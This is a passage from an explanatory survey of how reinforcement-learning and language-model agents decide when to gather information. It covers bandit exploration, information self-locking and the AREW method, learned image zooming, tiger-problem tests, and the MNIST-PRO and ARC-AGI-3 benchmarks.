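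The researchers then asked the largest model to follow UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less. The model identified the correct arm in 87 percent of its calculations. But when its calculation was correct, it chose that arm only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

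When the researchers had the agent try every arm once at the start, the largest model did nearly as well as UCB. It could therefore use information about all the arms, but didn't collect that information on its own.

Reinforcement learning helped somewhat. The smallest model's coverage of the arms fell during the first 10,000 updates, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level by 30,000. Anyone who stopped the run early would have concluded that training made the model explore less. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new arm raised coverage from 50 to 70 percent and brought the model's total reward closer to UCB's.

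*When Greedy Wins*, discussed earlier, found that training made 7-billion-parameter models greedier, measured by how often they pulled the arm that looked best. Schmied and colleagues instead counted how many arms a model tried. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can try more arms at the beginning and still pull the best-looking arm more often afterwards.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues call for similar research on frontier models. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to the systems of late 2026.

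### Information self-locking

A bandit gives a reward after every choice, but many language-model agents train on an outcome reward, which they receive only for the final result. The training algorithm must then determine which questions contributed to that result. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that training this way can leave an agent unable to gather information well.

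They divide the agent's work into action selection (choosing what to ask or do) and belief tracking (updating its view of the task after the reply). In the two-door example, these correspond to reading the sign and learning what it means.

#### The two test tasks

In the preference task, the agent has a list of items, such as films, scored on several attributes, and must work out how much a simulated user cares about each attribute. In the main version, the agent picks two films and two or three attributes each turn, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone.

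If one film scores higher on every chosen attribute, the answer is obvious and reveals nothing about the user. Zou and colleagues therefore count a question as informative only if each film scores higher on at least one of those attributes. They measure belief tracking by whether the agent's estimate moves closer to the user's true preferences.

The other task, MediQ, gives the agent a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. The agent questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer. The researchers measure action selection by the number of new clinical facts each question reveals, and belief tracking by how much the agent's support for the correct answer rises relative to its support for the strongest alternative.

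They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on both tasks using PPO and an outcome reward. The reward rose, but the agent's questions didn't become more informative, and sometimes became less so. Belief tracking improved only a little. On the preference task with three attributes per question, only about 5 percent of the trained agent's questions were informative.

#### Replacing the patient's answers

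If reward rose but the agent's questions did not improve, the agent may have been learning to do the task without using the patient's answers. To check, the researchers replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown" and left the rest of the task unchanged.

| | Patient answers | Every answer is "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

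Training raised the score by 19.75 points when the patient answered and by 25 points when the patient didn't. The agent could therefore improve this much from the opening description alone. It also became more likely to keep its first judgment, and a measure of this consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the conversation had less effect on the agent's decisions after training. The smaller loss is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that already gets 55.5 percent right has fewer mistakes left for the answers to correct. The answers reduced the error rate by 15 percent before training, from 69.5 to 58.75 percent, and by 12 percent afterwards, from 44.5 to 39 percent. So the check shows clearly that training didn't make the agent better at using answers, but less clearly that it made the agent much worse. The paper's main results for this model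 on MediQ are 39.00 before ordinary training and 50.50 after, so the scores in the check presumably come from a different run or setting.

#### Why the two skills hold each other back

Training didn't reward good questions because the agent's own belief tracking hid their value. Zou and colleagues showed this in another test, where they kept the agent's questions and the replies fixed but had a stronger system update the beliefs. Hand-written rules could do this on the preference task, and a frontier model did it on MediQ. More informative questions were then much more consistently associated with higher reward.

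The paper turns this into a limit on how fast the two skills can improve. Let $I$ be how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and let $C$ be how much the agent's own belief moves towards the truth. When both are small, one training update of size $\eta$ can increase them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

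where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the task. An agent that can't use answers gets almost no signal to ask better questions, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little practice at using answers. For example, if these limits allow at most 1 percent growth per update, a tenfold improvement takes at least 231 updates. The PPO runs in the paper lasted 200.

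The result depends on several assumptions about how reward relates to belief, and it explains only why improvement is slow. These limits would apply even if asking questions carried no penalty, unlike the problem with the two doors and the sign.

Language-model agents that search for information can have similar trouble. *Beyond Outcome Reward*, a 2025 paper cited by Zou and colleagues, found that training on outcomes alone left search agents with systematic weaknesses in how they searched, which made their answers worse.

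#### Giving credit to informative steps

The proposed remedy, AREW, labels the steps within each episode. A question gets a positive label if it brings out new information and a negative one if it doesn't. A belief update generally gets a positive label if it raises the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer. Training then changes the advantage $A_t$ of each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} 1/n_+ & \text{if the label is positive} \\ -1/n_- & \text{if the label is negative} \\ 0 & \text{if there is no label} \end{cases}$$

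Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative labels in the episode, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an agent asks three informative questions and two uninformative ones. Each informative question gains $\lambda/3$ and each uninformative one loses $\lambda/2$, so the corrections add up to zero. The agent can't collect extra credit just by asking more questions, and the outcome reward stays the same.

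DREAM avoids a similar problem by training separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, whereas AREW keeps a single model and corrects the credit for each part of its work. Labelling belief updates requires the correct answer during training, but the deployed agent doesn't need it.

The table compares ordinary PPO with the version of AREW that labels both questions and belief updates. Qwen has 7 billion parameters and Llama 8 billion. The last column shows results for o4-mini, a larger commercial model from OpenAI that was not trained on these tasks.

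| Task | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, AREW | Llama, PPO | Llama, AREW | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 | 21.2 |
| MediQ | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 74.7 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 | 35.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 26.3 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 60 points, and the largest gain in the full results is 66.7. Gains that large are unusual and occurred in the preference task, where a simple rule identifies exactly which questions are uninformative. On MediQ, AREW added 7 to 11 points, and both trained models still scored below o4-mini.

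Zou and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model for telephone customer service. With ordinary training, it learned to have the customer carry out repairs and used its own tools less and less. With AREW, it kept using its tools, and its average reward after 70 steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training.

#### Where the labels fall short

AREW makes no correction when all the labels in an episode have the same sign. If an agent asks only useless questions, the method has no better question to favour. The agent must sometimes ask a good question by chance, and most remedies for agents that never look have the same requirement.

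The labels also may not reflect how useful the information is. In MediQ, a question counts as informative if the patient can answer it and the agent hasn't asked it before, even if the answer is irrelevant to the diagnosis. In the troubleshooting task, only a "yes" answer gets a positive label, though a "no" can rule out just as many faults.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects whether an agent completes a software task, then uses the results to design the training objective. This approach is closer to a value-of-information calculation, but it covers only a single round of questions.

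AREW's labels also overlap with the measures the researchers used to judge the agent's questions. By those measures, action selection on MediQ rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.54 with AREW. When GPT-5 graded the questions with a separate rubric, the score rose only from 0.28 to 0.34. On the preference task, both kinds of grading showed a large improvement.

Wrong labels reduce the benefit, though how much is unclear. In the preference task, AREW scored 80.3 with accurate labels, 40.0 with a tenth of them reversed and 65.0 with a fifth reversed. More errors should not improve the result, so chance differences between training runs must be large. Labels carry no information when half of them are reversed, yet the agent still scored 30.3 in that case, compared with 18.3 for ordinary PPO. Some of the smaller gains elsewhere may also be due to chance.

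A builder with accurate labels may not need AREW. When the researchers used accurate labels as an ordinary extra reward, the agent scored 73.7, so most of the improvement came from having the labels. AREW had a larger advantage when some labels were wrong, scoring 65.0 with a fifth of them reversed, compared with 32.3 for the extra reward. The builder also has to tune $\lambda$, because a weak correction did little and a strong one eventually made performance collapse.

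Several of the same researchers had earlier written a paper on a method called T³, which studied errors in an agent's beliefs. Zou and colleagues cite it for the point that early mistakes in a conversation can compound over later turns. For example, a medical agent that misreads the first answer may then ask about the wrong illness.

All the models in these training experiments had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the results show that outcome rewards can produce self-locking, but not that it occurs in frontier agents. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 21.2 on the preference task, but nobody had trained it for that task, so its score doesn't show what further training would do.

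### Learning where to look in an image

Language models that accept images can also clarify what they see by zooming in. This helps when the model first receives a reduced copy of the picture. Suppose a street sign is 80 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and the model receives a copy 1,000 pixels wide. The sign is 20 pixels wide in the copy and may be unreadable. If the model requests a section of the original 1,000 pixels wide, it gets the sign at its full 80 pixels. But zooming can't reveal anything the camera didn't record, such as what is inside a mug photographed from the side.

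OpenAI's 2025 model o3 could zoom in on parts of an image. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *ACTIVE-o3* that it did so inefficiently and often chose the wrong region. Their method separates choosing where to look from carrying out the task. It trains the choice by reinforcement learning, without requiring anyone to mark the correct region in the training images.

The training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a model make several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

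$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to read the street sign, and only the two that zoom in on it succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to zoom in on the sign again. ACTIVE-o3 uses a more elaborate reward that takes two forms, but it also learns by comparing attempts in this way.

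Zhu and colleagues report significant improvements over the methods they compared it with. Their tests included finding small or crowded objects and interpreting satellite and driving images. They report that the training preserved the model's general understanding of images. The results come from a model trained specially for the purpose. Their criticism of o3 may not apply to the frontier systems of late 2026.

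Learning to zoom can still fail the same way as learning to ask. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and none has an advantage, even if one zoomed in on the sign and then misread it. Zou and colleagues found that self-locking can also occur with GRPO, so making several attempts at each problem doesn't reliably prevent it. A builder could start with signs the model can already read once they are enlarged, so that zooming in on the right place earns a reward from the beginning.

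## Testing whether an agent looks when it should

Builders of an agent that zooms in, asks questions or raises its camera need to test whether it does so at the right times. Counting its looks can miss a serious failure. Suppose two household robots each clear 100 mugs, and from the side, neither can tell whether 30 of them hold coffee. One raises its camera over exactly those 30. The other raises it over 30 mugs picked at random, which on average include only 9 of the doubtful ones. Both look 30 times, but the second robot fails to check 70 percent of the doubtful mugs and needlessly checks 30 percent of the others.

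Those two error rates are more useful than the count, but they don't show whether the robot uses what it sees, or whether it would stop looking if looking became useless or heavily penalized. To find out, the builder has to change the conditions and see how the robot responds.

| What the builder changes | What a good agent does | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent looks (at random, or in a fixed order) | Scores higher when it chooses for itself | No difference, so its choices add nothing |
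| What it sees (a signal with no information) | Does much worse | No difference, so it ignores what it sees |
| How reliable each look is | Looks more as noise rises, then gives up when looking is nearly useless | Keeps looking at pure noise |
| The price of a look | Looks less as the price rises | Looks equally often at every price |
| How familiar the input is | Looks more where its guesses are worse | Makes more mistakes but looks no more often |

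### Random looks and empty signals

A comparison with random looks is fair only if the randomly moving agent has learned to make predictions from random looks. Schneider and colleagues trained theirs this way, on random touches. If a builder instead randomizes the movements of an agent that has already been trained, its predictor receives sequences of touches unlike those it trained on, which causes part of the drop in its score. The earlier test with random pokes on blocks has this weakness.

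A builder should also check which part of training a published score covers. The main comparison by Schneider and colleagues averages each agent's error over all of training, so an agent that learns slowly scores worse even if it ends up choosing its touches as well as a faster learner. Someone judging a finished agent needs the results from the end of training.

The tiger problem shows what to expect when the signal contains no information. Suppose each listen subtracts 1 from the return, and the agent listens until the reports favoring one door outnumber those favoring the other by three. With real reports, it earns 5.16 on average. If the builder secretly replaces each report with a coin toss, the same agent listens nine times on average and opens the wrong door half the time, so its average return falls to −54. This drop is a good sign because it shows that the reports determined which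 door the agent opened. An agent that always listened four times and then picked a door at random would average −49 with either kind of report.

The replacement signal should resemble what the agent normally observes. In the medical test described earlier, the researchers changed every answer to "Unknown". An agent that has never encountered a patient who answers this way might do badly just because the conversation is unfamiliar. Using answers from other episodes avoids this problem, provided they don't obviously contradict the case.

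### Noisier looks

The table shows how the best rule for the tiger problem changes with the accuracy of the reports, when each listen costs 1.

| Accuracy of each report | Lead to wait for | Expected listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Two | 2.2 | 7.49 |
| 85% | Three | 4.2 | 5.16 |
| 65% | Four | 11.3 | −9.80 |
| 55% | Three | 8.8 | −37.69 |
| 50% | None | 0 | −45 |

As the reports an agent gets by listening become noisier, it first needs more of them, but eventually each one is barely useful enough to justify the reward the agent gives up to get it. So if a builder makes the reports noisier and the agent listens more often, that alone doesn't show whether the agent has responded correctly.

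In the last row, the reports are no better than coin tosses, so the agent stays uncertain however long it listens. An agent that listened whenever it was uncertain would therefore never stop. QMDP is a planning shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after one step. It values listening at 9 however accurate the reports are, so here it keeps listening and never opens a door.

Unlike the previous test, this one requires the agent to have some indication of how reliable its reports are. The builder can include their accuracy in the agent's input and vary it during training.

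### The price test

A builder can also keep the reports the same and change what each one costs. As calculated earlier, waiting for a lead of three instead of two improves the expected outcome of opening a door by 2.72 and takes 1.55 more listens on average, so the two rules are equally good at a price of

$$\frac{2.72}{1.55} \approx 1.75$$

The same calculation for the other leads gives all the switching points. The best agent waits for a lead of three when the penalty for each listen is between about 0.34 and 1.75. It waits for a lead of two when the penalty is higher than that but below about 7.8, and it acts on a single report for penalties up to 38.5. Above 38.5, it opens a door without listening.

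| Price of each listen | Best rule | Expected listens | Best return | Return if the agent always waits for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lead of four | 5.7 | 8.75 | 8.55 |
| 1 | Lead of three | 4.2 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 4 | Lead of two | 2.7 | −4.06 | −7.56 |
| 20 | One report | 1 | −26.50 | −75.38 |
| 50 | Open at once | 0 | −45 | −202.54 |

An agent whose listening doesn't change with the penalty for listening is not weighing information against that penalty. It may have learned a habit that happens to suit the penalty it trained on. The builder should try a wide range of penalties because, as the last column shows, this habit loses only 0.2 points when the penalty is small but 158 when it is very large.

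Changing the penalty for looking is a fair test only if the agent knows the penalty. An agent trained with one penalty has no reason to behave differently when the builder changes it without any sign. The builder can instead show the agent the penalty in every episode, vary it during training and keep some values back for the test. Training a new agent at each penalty is also useful, but it tests the training method and not whether one policy can adapt.

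The rule that the agent must eventually open a door also matters, because an agent that could walk away with a reward of 0 should do so without listening whenever the penalty for listening exceeds about 2.5. A builder who overlooked this could see an agent ignore the reports at a penalty of 4 and wrongly conclude that it undervalued them.

An agent can listen less at higher prices and still judge poorly when to listen. QMDP listens less as the price rises, and it follows the best rule at the first four prices in the table, but its switching points are too high, at 0.60, 3.3, 16.5 and 55. At a price of 2.5 it still waits for a lead of three, and at 50 it still listens once. The most informative prices to test are therefore those just above the correct switching points, although the coin-toss reports reveal QMDP's flaw more clearly than any price does.

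### Comparing trained agents with the best possible agent

Few tasks have a known best rule, but researchers can test agents on those that do. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on 14 such tasks. In ten, the agent predicted the next item in a random sequence, and in four it chose between the two arms of a bandit. The hidden probabilities changed with each 20-step episode. The researchers compared each network with a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with the correct prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and acts to maximize expected return.

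For the prediction tasks, they measured how far apart the two agents' predictions were. Several different policies can be equally good on a bandit, so there they compared rewards over $K$ episodes:

$$d = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{20}\big(r_t^{\text{optimal}} - r_t^{\text{trained}}\big)\right|$$

By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents.

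Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained and optimal agents' memories by training another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checking whether the translated memory still produced the right outputs. Translating from the trained agent to the optimal one worked very well. The reverse sometimes failed, probably because the trained agents' memories included irrelevant details, such as the order in which heads and tails had come up.

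On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memories that could be mapped closely onto the optimal agent's. The researchers suspect that a large recurrent network stores its inputs even before training. Extracting a correct belief from an agent's memory therefore doesn't show that the agent acts on it, so a builder still needs the behavioural tests.

Every pull in these bandits earns a reward, so they have no action that, like listening, is useful only for its information. The result also depends on whether training finds the best policy. On the bandits with a sure reward described earlier, most of the RL² agents settled for the sure arm, even though they too had memory and trained across many tasks.

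A Bayes-optimal agent may not be the right standard for every job. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent maximizes only expected return, and that in a new situation it acts as if it knew how uncertain it was. The paper changes the training to make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. A builder might prefer such an agent where a rare mistake would be disastrous, but it could fail the price test by listening more than the expected return justifies.

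### Unfamiliar inputs

To test a robot on unfamiliar mugs, the builder keeps one kind, such as stoneware, out of training. The builder then measures how often the robot is wrong when it must act without looking, and how often it looks when free to choose. Suppose that without looking it is wrong about 5 percent of familiar mugs and 30 percent of stoneware ones, but it chooses to look into 20 percent of each. It is then failing to look more often into the mugs it is more likely to get wrong.

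If a robot trained without stoneware mugs looks into nearly every one, it may have detected that it is uncertain whether the mug is empty, or it may react to anything new. A test with empty glass mugs can separate these explanations. If glass mugs were also missing from training, they are just as new, but the robot can see through the side that they are empty. A robot that still raises its camera over them is probably responding to novelty.

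The builder should also force the robot to look into some stoneware mugs and check whether its choices improve. If they don't, the robot can't interpret the view from above, so it loses nothing by not looking.

### Reading digits through a small window

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for multimodal models, which accept both text and images. It separates choosing where to look from understanding the result. A mask covers a 224-pixel-wide picture of a handwritten digit, except for a movable window 64 pixels wide. At each step, the model either moves the window by 32 pixels or gives its answer. It has 36 steps for one digit and 78 for two digits side by side, enough to cover the whole picture.

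| Model | One digit, whole picture | One digit, through the window | Average steps, one digit | Two digits, through the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% | 75% | 8.2 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 49% | 12.3 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 37% | 5.7 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 23% | 16.0 | 0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 91% | 13% | 2.8 | 0% |

Each accuracy figure comes from 100 episodes, so it is uncertain by up to about ten points. Claude Sonnet 5 took the most steps of the ten models tested, so it would have ranked first on number of looks alone, but it read fewer than a quarter of the digits.

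To find out where the errors arose, Toh and colleagues ran a version in which the models saw only the current window and relied on their own written notes. They then pasted everything a model had seen into a single picture and asked the same model to read it. Claude Opus 5's accuracy rose from 41 to 76 percent on one digit and from 13 to 67 percent on two. The model had seen the same parts of the picture both times, so many of its errors must have come from combining or interpreting them. A builder can use this method on other tasks by keeping an agent's observations fixed and giving it a better record of them.

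Some models also stopped too soon. In the two-digit task, 323 of the 1,600 runs the researchers audited ended with an answer that named only one digit. In 238 of those, the model had never seen any part of the other digit. These runs used only about 15 of the 78 available steps.

Showing a model a merged picture while it is still exploring can lead it to stop early. With a picture that grew after each step, GPT-5.6 Terra took about 7 steps and read 31 percent of single digits. In its note-taking runs it took about 24 steps, and it read 56 percent when given a picture assembled from those runs.

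A third problem was failure to revise mistakes, which keeps further looking from helping. Toh and colleagues examined 39 failures by Gemini 3.7 Flash on two digits. In 17 of them, the model had misidentified a digit and carried the mistake forward, and in 15 of those, the wrong digit was still in its final answer.

When Gemini 3.7 Flash could write and run code, it often wrote programs to combine its glimpses without being told to. On single digits, it took nearly twice as many steps, and its accuracy rose from 75 to 88 percent. On two digits, its accuracy rose from 47 to 63 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra worked out a similar procedure and saved it in its notes, but used it in only about 2 percent of later episodes. The coding system's instructions may also have encouraged more thorough work, so the tools may not account for all of Gemini's improvement.

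MNIST-PRO shows whether a model looks enough to answer correctly. But its accuracy scores don't factor in the number of steps, so they can't show whether a model would stop at the right time if each step carried a penalty.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark that counts every step. Each of its 135 games takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. It has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, then apply what it has learned in later, harder levels.

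The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. Suppose a typical person who finished a level needed $h$ actions and the agent needed $a$. Its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* (2026) gives this as the official scorer's formula. The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, but the paper's text also gives 115 percent as the maximum.

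An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so an agent that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game scores at most $(1+2+3)/15 = 40$ percent. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but testing a button counts as much as carrying out a step of a plan. If a person needed 20 actions and the agent used 10 on tests before finishing in another 20, it would score 44 percent.

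The designers also tested whether random play could solve the levels. They required that it solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some lucky wins on the opening levels.

#### From 0.50 to 62.7 percent

At the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any AI model, 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, which Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, quotes as the model's standard score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

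These scores come from a standard set-up that gives models from every company the same simple interface. In the current version of the set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9 percent. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent, which is 34 points above its best result in the standard set-up, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

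Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW explains that these figures come from different tests, with the 7.8 percent coming from the standard set-up. In that set-up, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard set-up made its models forget too much. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support it. A low standard score can therefore mean that a model explored well and then lost track of what it had found.

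#### What a high score shows about looking

A high score is good evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules from a few trials. With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It can't have done this by blind search, which takes far more actions. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

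Using few actions is weaker evidence that the agent weighs the value of each look. The standard prompt says only that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and OpenAI confirms that models have no information about how the benchmark scores them. An agent can therefore use few actions without comparing the penalty for each one with what it would reveal. A builder could test for this comparison by telling the agent the penalty for each action and changing it between games.

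The games also lack much of what makes looking difficult elsewhere. Their rules are deterministic, so an agent never has to repeat a test to rule out noise. Some games have an undo button, which lets an agent easily reverse a bad experiment. Their designers meant them to test reasoning more than perception, so we can learn little from them about an agent that has misheard a sentence or can't see into a mug.

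Low scores are hard to interpret too. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text puzzles with rules as similar as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official, harder set of games, cleared every level of all five. The text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial logic, but the result suggests the model could often discover hidden rules when it didn't also have to reason about a grid.

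An agent can also score well by guessing. If a new game resembles puzzles from its training, the agent may infer the rules from the opening screen and act on them without testing them, which takes fewer actions. Pairs of games that look identical at the start but follow opposite rules would expose this guessing. An agent that first presses a button to see what it does would succeed in both games, while one that acts on its first guess would go wrong in one of them.
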